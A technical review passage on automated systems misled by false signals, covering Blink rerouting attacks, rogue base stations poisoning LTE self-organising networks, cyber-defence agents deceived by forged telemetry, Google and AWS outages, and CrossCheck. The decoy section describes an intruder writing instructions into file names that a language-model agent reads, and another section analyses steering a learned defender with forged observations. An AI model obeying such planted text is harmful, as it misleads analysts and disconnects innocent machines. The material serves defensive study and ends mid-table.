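For Blink, Meier and colleagues suggest checking the timing of retransmissions. How long a sender waits before resending a packet depends on its usual round-trip time to the destination. A switch could measure these times across many flows, estimate the pattern of retransmissions that a real break would cause, and reroute only if the observed pattern matched. To fake that pattern, an attacker would need to know the round-trip times of other people's connections, which are hard to observe from outside. The idea seems good, but Meier and colleagues only sketched it.

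They also considered more general remedies, each of which has a cost:

- Authenticating the packets would mean changing the internet's most common protocols and doing cryptography that programmable switches could not do at the time.
- Relying on several independent signals works only if one attacker can't manipulate them all, which is difficult to establish.
- Probing the path before rerouting takes time, and Blink's purpose is to save time.

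More broadly, they proposed that a slower "supervisor" program outside the switch limit what the fast part may do. They left open how the two could work together without losing the speed.

Pathak, Harish S A and colleagues built and tested a detector along these lines in *Anomaly Detection in In-Network Fast ReRoute Systems* (2024). They first reproduced the attack on Blink using recordings of real internet traffic. The attack needed less malicious traffic when the network was already losing packets, because some genuine flows were also retransmitting.

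The detector examines how long each retransmitting flow has been in Blink's sample. In normal traffic, most had been there for 8 to 12 seconds, while the attacker's flows have to stay longer to build up. Every 0.6 seconds the detector sorts the flows into ten groups by duration and calculates

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{10} \frac{(E_j - O_j)^2}{E_j},$$

where $O_j$ is the number of flows observed in group $j$ and $E_j$ is the number expected from normal traffic. A large total means that the sample doesn't look normal, and the detector raises an alert.

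Pathak and colleagues tested it on eight recordings into which they had mixed attack traffic. It missed none of the roughly 600 time windows in which an attack was under way, and it raised the alarm before Blink rerouted. On 28 clean recordings of a minute each, it gave false alarms in 0.3 per cent of 2,800 windows. (They also report a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent on 200 clean windows from the attack recordings, which can't be exact, since a single false alarm would make it 0.5 per cent.)

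Because the windows are very short, a rate of 0.3 per cent amounts to about eight false alarms in 28 minutes of traffic to one destination. At that rate, a switch watching a hundred destinations would produce about 30 a minute, far too many for a person to investigate. The rate would be more tolerable if an alert only stopped Blink from rerouting, because a false alarm would then do harm only when the path really had failed.

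The test provides little evidence about that case. Pathak and colleagues classed a recording as a failure if more than 15 per cent of its flows were retransmitting, which they describe as a potential sign of a broken link. Blink does not react until half of its sample is retransmitting, so the "failures" may include few or no real breaks. This matters because a detector that blocked rerouting during a real break would defeat Blink's purpose.

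The same approach worked on RouteScout, a research system that divides traffic between paths according to their delays. The first version of the detector missed attacks that used fairly small false delays. After Pathak and colleagues divided the measurements more finely, it missed none, though they apparently checked this on the same recordings in which the first version had missed attacks. None of the attacks tried to evade the detector. The researchers had not yet put the detector on a network device, so they could not measure how much it would slow one down.

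### From packets to reports

Other systems have the same kind of exposure as Blink. Google and Facebook both choose routes for their outgoing traffic partly by measuring how well each path performs. Meier and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that an attacker could slow some of the traffic to push it onto another path. They also describe Pytheas, a research system that adjusts video quality for a whole group of viewers based on their reports. If hijacked computers in the group report poor reception, everyone in it may get a worse picture.

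Mobile networks also rely on reports from their users' devices. A phone regularly measures the signals of nearby base stations, the radio equipment on phone masts, and sends the results to the station serving it. The network uses these reports to decide when to hand a call over from one station to the next. 4G (LTE) networks can also use them to reconfigure the stations themselves. A network that does this is called a self-organising network (SON), and it saves operators from sending engineers to plan and tune every mast by hand.

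Shaik and Borgaonkar (2018), in *LTE Network Automation under Threat*, showed how a rogue base station could turn these functions against the network, mainly by using phones to pass false information to real base stations. In an earlier study with colleagues, *Practical Attacks Against Privacy and Availability in 4G/LTE Mobile Communication Systems* (2015), they had targeted the phones themselves, using rogue stations to locate them and cut off their service.

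The phone encrypts its measurement reports, so an outsider can't alter them in transit, but an attacker can change what the phone measures. Base stations identify themselves in unauthenticated broadcasts, so a rogue station can copy the identity of a real one. An uncompromised phone then measures the rogue station's signal correctly, attributes it to the real station, and sends the report over a secure connection. Authenticating the AWS network alarm has the same limit, because it doesn't verify that the conditions that triggered the alarm are genuine.

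### Three functions that a rogue station can misuse

| Automatic function | Normal purpose | False sign | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour discovery | Connects new base stations to those around them | Identities of real stations appear in the wrong place | A flood of messages between stations, and failed handovers |
| Identity conflict repair | Gives adjacent cells different identity numbers | Two nearby cells seem to share a number | A real station restarts and is out of service for up to 7–8 minutes |
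| Handover analysis | Finds stations that handle calls badly | Failed handovers that seem to involve a real station | Dropped calls, and the network may stop using the real station |

The identity conflict is the simplest case. Each cell, the area that a station's antenna covers, needs a different number from its neighbours so that phones can tell them apart. When a station detects a clash, it restarts to take a new number. A rogue station can trigger this restart by broadcasting the target station's number. During the restart, phones have to move to another 4G station or fall back to 2G or 3G.

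Misleading handover analysis takes longer but can do more lasting damage. Suppose a caller's phone detects a strong signal from the rogue station that seems to come from a neighbouring station. The network tells the phone to switch to the neighbour, but the rogue station lacks the security keys to continue the call, so the call drops. The phone then reports the failure to the real network and wrongly names the neighbour. After enough of these reports, the network treats the neighbour as faulty. It may adjust the neighbour's coverage, stop sending calls to it or, in some cases, disconnect it.

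A jammer can also disrupt phone service, but Shaik and Borgaonkar say it works only while it is switched on and affects everything on its frequency. Their attack can target a particular operator, and its effects persist after the rogue station has gone because the network needs time to collect new statistics and undo its changes. They report that a rogue station can discredit a real one within two minutes.

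### What the tests covered

Shaik and Borgaonkar used a small computer and a software-controlled radio that together cost about $300, along with recent 4G phones and base stations with self-organising functions. They did not name the base stations, for security reasons. They ran the active attacks inside a Faraday cage, a shielded enclosure that keeps radio signals in, to avoid affecting other people's phones. On a live network, they only listened, with the operator's permission.

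These precautions were proper, but they limit the evidence. Shaik and Borgaonkar write that an attack could shut down service across two square kilometres of a city, which nobody can confirm inside a cage. The claim is plausible because a rogue station that reaches only a few phones could still cause a mast serving a much larger area to restart. They also based some of the wider consequences on equipment manuals and conversations with operators. In the slides for their talk, they list phone chips from four makers as affected, based on tests, and products from four network suppliers, based on documentation. They give no success rates.

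Two equipment suppliers, two large European operators and GSMA, the operators' trade association, acknowledged the weaknesses. Their acknowledgement is better evidence than the cage tests that real networks have the problem, although it doesn't establish how many stations would respond in the same way. According to the slides, 90 per cent of operators support self-organising functions. An operator can switch these functions off, have a person confirm each change, or let the network apply changes by itself. The slides don't give the share of operators that let the network act without confirmation.

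Shaik and Borgaonkar proposed four kinds of protection. Base stations could sign their broadcasts so that phones could reject forgeries. The network could check phones' reports before acting on them, although this raises compatibility and battery-life problems. The automatic functions could use more evidence for each decision. Phone chips could detect rogue stations, a method the researchers were working on with a supplier. Operators and GSMA suggested a simpler approach of using less automation and changing cell numbers only during maintenance periods.

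### Standards since 2018

3GPP, which writes the technical standards for mobile networks, began drafting a study of false base stations in late 2018. Its *Study on 5G security enhancements against False Base Stations (FBS)* (2023) cites work by Shaik and his colleagues and calls the problem "SON poisoning". It plays down the danger on the grounds that the attacks would be local and expensive to scale up, and that only poor products would suffer outages because well-made ones already allow for false reports.

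The first reason is fair, since a radio transmitter affects only the cells around it. The second is hard to assess because 3GPP does not identify the well-made products or offer test results for them, and Shaik and Borgaonkar did not name the stations that restarted. An operator could not tell from these two sources whether it had bought a well-made product or one that would restart.

The study gathered 27 candidate solutions to the problems it covered, but reached no conclusion on SON poisoning, protecting broadcasts or detecting false stations. It recommended better protection for the message a phone sends to resume a connection, but that would not stop these attacks.

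Signing broadcasts is hard, partly because phones that travel abroad would need a way to trust the keys of foreign networks. A signature also proves only who wrote a broadcast, so a rogue station could record a genuine one and replay it. Adding the time to the message would help only if phones and stations kept their clocks closely aligned. A phone that refused every unsigned station could end up with no service. Signatures that can resist quantum computers would also take up much more of the broadcast. According to 3GPP, a signature takes 64 bytes with a common current method and 2,420 bytes with Dilithium, a quantum-resistant method.

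In the meantime, 5G operators can look for rogue stations in the same reports that the attack corrupts. An annex to 3GPP's *Security architecture and procedures for 5G System* gives examples of how to do this but leaves the method to each network. One of 3GPP's *Examples of using measurement reports* is to compare the identities and frequencies that phones report with the operator's own records. Another is to compare reports from several phones and discard any that disagree. This second method works against a single phone that sends false reports, but it is less useful against a rogue station, because every phone nearby will measure the same false signal and their reports will agree. Ericsson sells software that compares reports with network records and alerts the operator's security staff.

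Researchers have also tried to reduce the computing that signing requires. *An Enhanced Group Key-Based Security Protocol to Protect 5G SON Against FBS* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a phone should ask a trusted part of the network to validate the broadcasts it receives. Park and colleagues proved that the protocol meets its security requirements and found that it needed less computing than the alternatives. A proof about a protocol's design does not show how well it would work with millions of phones.

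Rogue stations can still interfere with 5G networks. In *Integrity Under Siege*, Xu, Loscri and Rouvoy (2025) placed one between a phone and a test network. It forged the phone's request for a type of service, and the network automatically assigned the phone to a slower one, cutting its bandwidth by 95 per cent. In some versions of the attack, the core network recorded no errors. The attack works only if the operator has left certain messages unencrypted, which the standard allows and researchers have observed in commercial networks. It does not change the base stations' own settings, so it is not evidence that the 2018 attacks still work, and no one seems to have published a repeat of those on current 5G equipment.

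The next opportunity to change the broadcasts is 6G. Ericsson's *Designing 6G security* (2026) explains that a new generation can include protections that would have broken compatibility with older phones and networks. In February 2026, Samsung, SK Telecom and InterDigital proposed adding the problem to 3GPP's 6G work. Their 3GPP paper, *System Information protection and base station authenticity/paging protection* (2026), calls for phones to be able to verify what base stations broadcast. 3GPP's *Study on Security for the 6G System* (2026), an early draft from the same month, lists only two radio problems for study, and neither is broadcast protection or SON poisoning. Many of the draft's headings were still empty, so both may still be added.

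### A prototype and a working network

The evidence on Blink is more precise than that on phone networks, but Blink was a research prototype. Meier and colleagues knew its exact rule, so they could calculate when it would fail and check the answer by simulation. Shaik and Borgaonkar had to work with unnamed commercial products and a cage, but they studied technology built into networks that people used every day to make calls.

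The commercial function also seems to have been easier to mislead than Blink. Blink requires retransmissions on half of its 64 sampled flows, which takes an attacker minutes of sustained traffic to produce. The base station restarted because of a single number that anyone with a cheap radio could broadcast. Blink's designers had to allow for noise because packet loss is constant. Clashes between cell numbers are presumably rarer, so a simple rule would have caused little trouble until somebody created clashes on purpose.

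Operators can delay correcting a duplicate cell number. Two cells that share a number cause failed handovers and poor calls, but the network can often keep running until a maintenance period at night, when a restart affects fewer people. Blink, however, cannot wait even a few minutes for a person to approve a new path, because ordinary routing might find one in that time.

Requiring a person's approval would help less with handover analysis, because an engineer relying on the phones' failure reports would also blame the wrong station. The station's own records of the calls it handled, or a visit to the mast with a radio scanner, would provide better evidence.

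## Cyber-defence agents that act on forged observations

A rogue base station can make a phone network stop using a working mast. Forged observations can similarly make a cyber-defence agent disconnect a company's working computers, because disconnecting machines from the network is a common way to contain an intruder. Most research on these agents assumes the forger has already broken in, so it measures how much the agent's responses add to the damage.

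### From an alert to an isolated machine

A cyber-defence agent watches a network for intruders and chooses how to respond. The one in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) uses a language model and checks system logs and network traffic at regular intervals for signs such as failed logins, a scan for open ports or an unauthorised program. When it finds one, the model picks a response, such as blocking traffic, stopping the program, changing passwords, isolating the machine or setting up a decoy. The agent has administrator credentials and full documentation of the network.

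*PocketAgents* (2026) puts a check between the model and the network. A sensor's alert starts an agent, which reads a limited set of telemetry and returns a report requesting an action. Ordinary software carries out the request only if the action is on an approved list. *PocketAgents* concedes that a crafted log line or a misleading program name could steer the agent to a wrong conclusion. A misled agent with permission to isolate machines can still isolate the wrong one. A further check could require the target to appear in the telemetry, but an uncompromised machine may well appear there too.

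Many research agents use reinforcement learning instead of a language model. The agent tries out actions against simulated attacks, receives a numerical reward for good results, and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that links each observation to an action. It tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

the expected total of the rewards $r_t$ over all steps $t$, where $\gamma$ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

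Researchers often train cyber-defence agents in CAGE Challenge 2, a simulated company network. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) explains that the attacker starts with access to one user's machine. The defender can inspect machines, remove malicious programs or restore a machine to a clean state. It loses points for restoring a machine, according to *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026), so an agent can't score well by restoring every machine at the first sign of an attack.

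Agents in such simulators see only part of the network, but their observations are usually not forged. Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues noted in *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021) that CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE challenges, did not yet include attackers who try to mislead the defender. An agent trained without such attackers gets no reward for treating an observation as possibly forged.

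### An intruder who behaves like an ordinary user

Molina-Markham and colleagues, of the research organisation MITRE and the US National Security Agency, built a simulator that includes deceptive attackers. In their example, the attacker aimed to find valuable files on a network of ten machines and copy them out.

At each step the defender chose a machine and either isolated it or moved it to a honey network, a fake network where an intruder can do no real harm. It based the choice on counts for each machine, including file transfers, web requests, remote logins, failed requests and signs of scanning. The defender received a higher reward for trapping the attacker than for isolating it, and a penalty for acting against innocent machines. A round ended when the attacker stole a real or fake file, or after 100 steps.

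The best version of the defender did well against an attacker who used only known techniques. It learned to let the attacker "win" inside the fake network, and its average reward approached 1. Molina-Markham and colleagues then kept the same learning method and settings but had the attacker mix in actions that ordinary users also perform. The defender failed to learn a suitable policy, and the attacker stole the real files most of the time. They report this result as learning curves, with no overall figure.

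The attacker had remote-control programs on the machines it had compromised, but could not tamper with the switches or the software that controlled the network. It did not alter any logs, and the defender's counts accurately recorded what the compromised machines had done. The extra activity presumably made these machines look like busy, uncompromised ones, so any rule strict enough to catch them would also have incurred penalties for isolating machines that ordinary users needed.

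The attacker deceived the defender during training, which security researchers call poisoning. Fooling an agent that has finished training is called evasion. A real intruder would not have the opportunity to poison an agent trained entirely in a simulator, but might if the agent kept learning on the live network. A less dramatic explanation for the result is that it is harder to learn to beat an attacker who blends in. Some versions of the defender failed even without deception, so the learning was already fragile.

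Molina-Markham and colleagues also outline a more ambitious attack that makes the defender take particular actions. The adversary replaces the defender's reward $r_t$ with a reward of its own, $\hat r_t$, and works out which false observation $\hat o$ would push the defender's policy towards maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi(a\mid \hat o)}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \hat r_t\right],$$

where $\pi(a\mid \hat o)$ is the probability that the defender takes action $a$ when it sees $\hat o$. The adversary then has to find realistic behaviour that would produce that observation. They left the full implications to future work, so their experiment is evidence that deception can ruin a defender's training, but not that an attacker can control what the defender does. In a companion paper, Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley (2021), in *Network Defense is Not a Game*, advise against using such learning to defend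 networks without strong protection against attacks on the agent itself.

### Choosing the defender's next move

According to Burbano's summary of the project, *Steerability of Autonomous Cyber-Defense Agents by Meta-Attackers* (Burbano, Sasahara and Cardenas, 2025) formally analyses an attacker who has partly compromised a defence agent and wants to steer it towards the attacker's own goals. Pasquini and colleagues note that such an attacker can alter or create logs and alerts directly. The analysis is meant to help defenders find the components that would give an attacker the greatest advantage, and protect those first.

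For an agent whose policy is fixed and always gives the same answer to the same observation, a simple expression shows why some components matter more than others. Divide the observation into $v$, the signals the attacker can forge, and $u$, the rest. The attacker can then obtain any action in the set

$$\{\pi(u, v') : v' \in V\},$$

where $V$ contains every value the attacker can give the forged signals. If the set contains only one action, forging those signals achieves nothing. If it includes both "isolate the payment server" and "do nothing", the attacker can choose between an outage and being left alone. Defenders should therefore protect the signals that add the most harmful actions to the set, which need not be the ones that are easiest to forge.

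Molina-Markham and colleagues called direct tampering unrealistic. They argued that cryptography can protect the integrity of logs, and that an attacker strong enough to rewrite them would hardly need to start with the AI. But cryptography protects a record only after a machine has written it, and an intruder who controls the machine can make it write and sign false entries. The second argument is fair if the attacker controls every log. However, an intruder may control only one computer and its logs while the agent has power over the whole network, so steering the agent could still benefit the intruder.

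### A cautious rival for the defender

Some defences try to keep an agent from taking drastic action on ambiguous evidence. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes one such system, the Causal Multi-Agent Decision Framework (C-MADF), which combines a causal model with two competing agents.

C-MADF first uses past telemetry to learn which events cause others, rather than just tend to occur with them. It then turns this causal model into a one-way chart of the steps an investigation may take. The agent must follow this chart, so it can't isolate a machine before going through the required evidence-gathering steps.

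Two learned policies then evaluate each permitted step. One looks for threats and favours action, while the other is more cautious and challenges the first. Zhang and colleagues call the cautious one the Red Team, a name that usually means the attackers. C-MADF measures how far the two disagree and combines this with the strength of the evidence and the quality of the explanation to produce a score, which helps decide whether the system acts by itself or refers the case to a person.

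Zhang and colleagues tested C-MADF on CICIoT2023, a public dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices. C-MADF raised a false alarm on 1.8 per cent of harmless cases, compared with 8.4 to 11.2 per cent for three earlier systems. It was correct in 99.7 per cent of its alarms (precision) and caught 96.1 per cent of attacks (recall).

These figures are consistent only if the test data contained about six attacks for every harmless case. Attacks are much rarer on real networks. If one case in a thousand were an attack, the same error rates would make about 19 out of 20 alarms false. C-MADF would still improve on the earlier systems, but it would need its referral step far more often than the 99.7 per cent suggests.

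The headline results also measure how well C-MADF sorts recorded traffic, not how well it resists an adversary who forges telemetry. The chart should help against a single suspicious alert, because the agent must look for more evidence before it acts. But forged evidence could satisfy the required steps too. If both policies rely on the same forged records, they may well agree, and the system would treat their agreement as a reason for confidence. The design should therefore work best against forgeries that conflict with other evidence.

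### Checking one set of records against another

HunterAgent looks for such conflicts by comparing records from several sources. After an alert, it reconstructs what the intruder did so that security staff can decide how to respond. It does not repair anything or isolate machines.

Intruders often erase logs or disguise which program started another, which leaves gaps in the evidence. A language model can fill a gap with a plausible story, but the story may be false or even impossible. *HunterAgent* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the model propose missing steps, but only a separate program with fixed rules can confirm them.

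Suppose an intruder has erased the record of a malicious program contacting an outside server. The model proposes that the program opened a connection. The checking program looks for a trace of it in a source the intruder may have missed, such as the log of a network device. The two addresses, the two port numbers and the protocol must match exactly, and the times must be close. For a proposed program launch, the rules require the same program and user, a similar start time and a consistent chain of parent programs. In simplified notation, HunterAgent confirms a proposed step $e$ when

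$$\text{valid}(e) \;\wedge\; \bigvee_{r \in R} \text{match}(e, r),$$

where $R$ is the set of surviving records from other sources. In words, the step must have a valid form and match at least one of those records.

If nothing matches, HunterAgent may keep the step as an unconfirmed lead, but it assigns a penalty, which is higher if the step is unlike known attacks or its timing is unusual for the operating system. Zhao and colleagues set a limit on the total penalty by removing links from records of normal activity and measuring the penalty for reconstructing them. When an investigation exceeds the limit, HunterAgent stops and reports that the evidence is insufficient.

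They tested it on three public datasets and 40 attack traces of their own. They scored the reconstructions with F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Here precision is the share of the reconstruction that is correct, and recall is the share of the real attack that it recovers. HunterAgent's average F1 was 86.1 per cent. The rate at which reconstructed paths contained invented links was 6.4 per cent, down from 61.5 per cent for an unrestricted agent. (Zhao and colleagues give the F1 lead over the best competing agent as 26.7 points in one place and 28.4 in another.)

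When 70 per cent of the targeted logs were deleted, HunterAgent stopped safely in 95.7 per cent of investigations, and its precision stayed above 84 per cent. It recovered less of the attack but mostly avoided fabricating details.

The rule for confirming a step requires only one matching record and assumes that the intruder has not tampered with the surviving sources. A forged record may therefore confirm a step that never happened, whereas a missing record only leaves a step unconfirmed. When Zhao and colleagues forged part of one source, the F1 score fell from 85.7 to 81.0. This fairly small loss suggests that limited forgery does not ruin the whole reconstruction. However, an F1 score does not distinguish between missing steps and false ones, and false steps are more dangerous if somebody uses the reconstruction to choose which machines to isolate.

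HunterAgent's main protection is that it can stop when it runs out of evidence. It needs at least one intact source at the relevant level of the operating system, and it stops if an intruder erases everything there. But if an intruder could forge consistent entries everywhere, the evidence would appear sufficient and this protection would not be triggered.

### What an intruder writes in a trap

A decoy makes it easier to tell whether an alert is real. It is a resource that looks valuable but has no legitimate use, so almost anyone who touches it is suspect. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) placed a decoy in S3, Amazon's file storage service, and connected it to a language-model agent that investigates any access.

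In a normal storage folder, an intruder with a stolen password looks much like the developer it was stolen from, because both list and download files through the same service. A decoy removes that ambiguity and lets the agent examine a small set of events around the intrusion instead of the account's whole history, most of which is harmless. This saves money and gives the agent less irrelevant activity to misread.

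Manivannan and Alharthi ran ten scenarios that included listing, downloading and deleting files. The agent fully reconstructed nine of them and produced a report in four to five minutes. The researchers could trace every assertion in the reports to something the agent had observed.

That last result is less reassuring about planted facts than about invented ones. The intruder chooses the names of any files they upload or request, and Amazon records those names exactly as received. If the decoy accepts uploads, the intruder can write a message to the agent in a file name, which then becomes part of what the agent observes. Manivannan and Alharthi warn that the agent might adopt the intruder's version of events, look into things outside the investigation, or pass false evidence to an analyst. Analysts might be especially inclined to trust this evidence because the system's other findings are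 well supported.

Visitors to an ordinary website can mislead operations agents in the same way, but an agent is unusually likely to read an intruder's text when it comes from a decoy. Contact with the decoy remains strong evidence of an intrusion, regardless of the text's content.

Manivannan and Alharthi recommend separating the fields that Amazon fills in from those the intruder supplies. The system would shorten the intruder's text, neutralise special characters and mark it as data before the model reads it. Their prototype follows part of this advice by using only Amazon's fields to decide which events belong together, so planted text can't change the grouping. It does not implement the rest, which they consider essential before anyone uses such a system in production.

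Unlike AIOpsShield, this approach would keep the intruder's words, which could still mislead the model. Manivannan and Alharthi list no scenarios with planted instructions, and they tested on a single cloud service and scored the results themselves. Their tests are evidence that decoys can support quick investigations, but not that an agent can safely read what an intruder leaves in a decoy.

### From simulated networks to security teams

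In the simulation by Molina-Markham and colleagues, no analyst could question or reverse the defender's decisions. In a company, the people who use an isolated machine would complain, and an analyst might reconnect it within minutes. Or the analyst might trust the agent and investigate an innocent colleague while the real intruder continued elsewhere. A simulation without people can't show which is more likely, so nobody can convert the defender's lost reward into hours of downtime or numbers of stolen files.

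The rewards are also partly a matter of opinion. Molina-Markham and colleagues acknowledge that organisations value security goals differently and that it is hard to judge how much worse one outcome is than another. A hospital might accept a small theft of data to keep its machines connected, while a bank might not. An agent that does well under one set of rewards could make poor choices under another, even when its observations are true.

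Simulated attackers are often too predictable as well. CAGE 2 includes harmless activity that causes false alarms, but its attackers follow fixed scripts, as *Beyond CAGE* (2022) explains. An agent can score well by learning the script, but a real intruder can change tactics after seeing how the defence responds.

Emulation, which runs real programs on virtual machines, is more realistic than simulation but much slower. Molina-Markham and colleagues trained their defender for about 120,000 rounds. An emulated round on ten machines took about ten minutes, so running 120,000 of them one after another would take more than two years. With 100 machines, a single round could take over two hours. Running many copies at once helps, but emulation is slow enough that researchers do most of the training in simplified simulations.

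Even a good emulation may leave out the other software that defends a real network. Commercial endpoint products can block programs by themselves, and their behaviour may change during a test, so researchers have to work out whether the agent or the endpoint product stopped an attack.

Evidence from actual use would settle some of these questions, but *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) reported that autonomous defence agents were not yet in practical use. Experiments on learned defenders can reveal weaknesses to fix before companies adopt the agents, but they can't show how often forged observations mislead working security teams.

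## Outages from wrong signals, and cross-checking as a remedy

False signals also cause outages when nobody forges them. Amazon has published a detailed account of one such outage, and researchers have studied five years of similar outages at Google. These failures affected real customers, so they are better evidence of how automation responds to false signals in production than the simulated attacks on cyber-defence agents. The work at Google also produced CrossCheck, a system for cross-checking signals, which means comparing them with other evidence about the same state before acting on them.

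### Health checks that failed on healthy equipment

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a long outage hit Amazon's cloud data centres in Northern Virginia. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, it began when two copies of an address-updating program interfered with each other and left a blank DNS record for DynamoDB, a database service that many other services depend on. This initial fault did not involve health checks. Engineers had to repair the record by hand, which took a little over two and a half hours.

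The trouble with health checks started later, at 5:30 a.m., and involved load balancers, which spread incoming connections across many servers. A separate health-check system regularly tests the equipment and removes anything that fails from service. By 5:30, Amazon could start new servers again, but the settings that connect each one to the network were arriving late. The health-check system put some new servers into use before their connections were ready, and some checks then failed even though the equipment under test was healthy.

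The results alternated between failure and success, so the automation repeatedly removed equipment from DNS and put it back. This overloaded the health-check system, and the resulting delays triggered failover. Failover takes a whole availability zone (one or more data centres that Amazon keeps separate from the rest) out of service for a load balancer. Customers got connection errors if their remaining zones could not carry the load.

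Monitoring software detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36, engineers switched off automatic failover, all the healthy equipment came back into service, and the connection errors stopped. They switched failover on again at 2:09 p.m., soon after the problems with new servers had ended. During those four and a half hours, a zone that had really failed might have kept receiving traffic until someone intervened. That risk was reasonable because the automation was removing working capacity when customers were short of it.

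Some of the automated responses were harder to reverse than a change of address. From 7:04, automated systems terminated machines that support Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand, because health checks had failed. Amazon was still struggling to start new machines, so part of Lambda was short of capacity until 11:27. People calling companies that use Amazon Connect, a call-centre service, heard busy tones or silence.

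### Safeguards for missing signals

Load balancers have some protection against bad health checks. According to AWS's *Health checks for Network Load Balancer target groups*, if all of a customer's servers fail their checks in every zone at once, the balancer "fails open" and sends traffic to all of them. This is sensible, because the alternative is to send traffic nowhere. It doesn't help when only some of the checks are wrong, because the balancer then sends all traffic to the servers that still pass.

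The checks also use a consensus mechanism, so no single checker decides whether a server is healthy. This should catch one faulty checker, but it is less useful if several checkers have the same fault, which could easily happen if network settings arrive late.

Another failure in the same outage shows how a wrong answer can be worse than none. Amazon had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-information system if that system stopped responding. During the outage the system kept responding, but with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

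AWS does not mention an attacker in its account of the outage. But the automation treated a failed check as enough reason to remove equipment, so someone who could make the checks fail could presumably have caused the same removals. AWS plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove during failover, which would reduce the damage but not make the checks more accurate.

### A third of Google's major outages

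Google's wide-area network (WAN) connects its data centres around the world. A central program, the controller, sets the paths that traffic takes. It needs two inputs: the topology (a map of the working links and their capacities) and the demand (a table of how much traffic flows from each entry point to each exit).

Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *CrossCheck*, examined the reports on every major outage in a large cloud network between 2019 and 2024. Slides for their talk at the networking conference NSDI 2026 identify the network as Google's. The most common root cause, behind more than a third of the outages, was an input that did not match the real state of the network. They don't give the number of outages, so it is hard to tell how precise that share is. They also note that an earlier study of over 100 Google outages did not find incorrect inputs to be the leading cause, perhaps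 because it was nearly ten years old and covered other kinds of network too.

In one outage, an update introduced a bug into the programs that collect link information from routers. The programs stopped waiting for every router to reply, so the resulting map of the network left out about a third of the available capacity. The controller chose the best paths based on this incomplete map, but they couldn't carry all the traffic, so the network slowed some of it down and became congested.

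Another bug more closely resembled Amazon's alternating health checks. Some routers sent certain telemetry messages twice, and one copy, at random, reported that no packets had arrived. The control software therefore classified working connections as faulty and stopped using them.

More thorough testing of the controller would not have prevented either failure, because it made good decisions for the inputs it received. Google did check the inputs, but the incomplete map passed because it wasn't empty and no region had lost all its capacity. Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *The Case for Validating Inputs in Software-Defined WANs*, point out that such inputs are usually possible values that are untrue at the time. A stricter rule, such as rejecting any map that loses a third of its capacity, might have stopped this outage but would also reject an accurate map after an earthquake that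 removed that much capacity.

### What CrossCheck compares

CrossCheck tests both of the controller's inputs against measurements from the routers. It collects three kinds:

- **Link status.** The router at each end of a link reports whether it detects a physical signal and whether it is exchanging regular "heartbeat" messages with the other end.
- **Byte counters.** Each router counts the bytes it sends and receives on every link. CrossCheck samples the counters every ten seconds.
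- **Forwarding tables.** These show where each router sends the traffic it receives, so CrossCheck can work out which links a given demand should cross.

Google measures demand on the servers that send the traffic, so the routers' byte counters provide separate evidence about demand. Google builds the topology partly from the same physical status reports that CrossCheck reads, so the separate evidence about the topology comes from the heartbeats and counters.

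The comparison relies on conservation of flow. Traffic that one router sends down a link should arrive at the other end, and traffic that enters a router should leave it. The load on each link should also match the load predicted from the demand table and forwarding tables.

These rules never hold exactly in practice, because packets are in transit during a measurement, some get lost, clocks differ slightly, and paths change. In two weeks of data from Google's network, the counters at the two ends of a link differed by less than 4 per cent on 95 per cent of links. Predictions from the demand table were less accurate, with errors of more than about 5.6 per cent on a quarter of links. *Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering* (2025) reports that when several controllers on another operator's large commercial network estimated demand for the same period, their figures differed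 by over 10 per cent for a quarter of the routes.

### Repairing a bad measurement

Before CrossCheck tests the demand, it corrects faulty router measurements. Take an invented network with three routers in a row, A, B and C, each connected to a data centre. The demand is 40 gigabits per second from A to B, 30 from A to C and 50 from B to C. Traffic from A to C passes through B, so the link from A to B should carry 70. Its real load is 71, but a bug makes router A report that it is sending nothing. CrossCheck has five estimates for this link:

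- 0, from A's counter of bytes sent
- 71, from B's counter of bytes received
- 70, from the demand and forwarding tables
- 71, from the balance at A, where 71 entered from the data centre and had no other way out
- 71, from the balance at B, where 121 left and only 50 entered from B's own data centre

CrossCheck groups estimates that lie within 5 per cent of each other and chooses the group with the most support. Here four estimates agree, so it rejects the zero. If B's counter were missing as well, the other three would still be enough.

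The neighbouring counters used for the balances may also be wrong. CrossCheck therefore calculates each balance 20 times, choosing at random among the available readings for the neighbouring links. The most common result gets a vote weighted by the share of rounds that produced it. CrossCheck then finalises the value of the link with the strongest agreement and recalculates the others, repeating this until every link has a value. On Google's network this takes about ten seconds, well within the few minutes between the controller's decisions.

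Krentsel and colleagues proved that this method corrects any false counters on a single link, even if the counters at both ends are false, as long as the demand, the paths and the other links' counters are right apart from normal noise.

### When CrossCheck raises a warning

CrossCheck next compares the repaired loads with those the demand table predicts. One bad router should cause disagreements only on the links around it, while a bad demand table should cause them across the network. CrossCheck therefore counts the links that agree. If $\Delta_\ell$ is the percentage difference between the predicted and repaired loads on link $\ell$, it accepts the demand when

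$$\frac{\text{number of links with } \Delta_\ell \le \tau}{\text{total number of links}} > \Gamma.$$

Otherwise it warns the operators. Both thresholds come from a period when operators know the network is running normally. The tolerance $\tau$ is the value that 75 per cent of the differences fall below, and $\Gamma$ is just under the lowest share of agreeing links in that period. For Google's network, two weeks of data gave $\tau = 5.588$ per cent and $\Gamma = 71.4$ per cent.

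Suppose a bug removes the traffic from A to C from the invented network's demand table. The connections to the data centres count as links too, which makes six:

| Link | Repaired load | Load predicted by the correct table | Load predicted with A to C missing |
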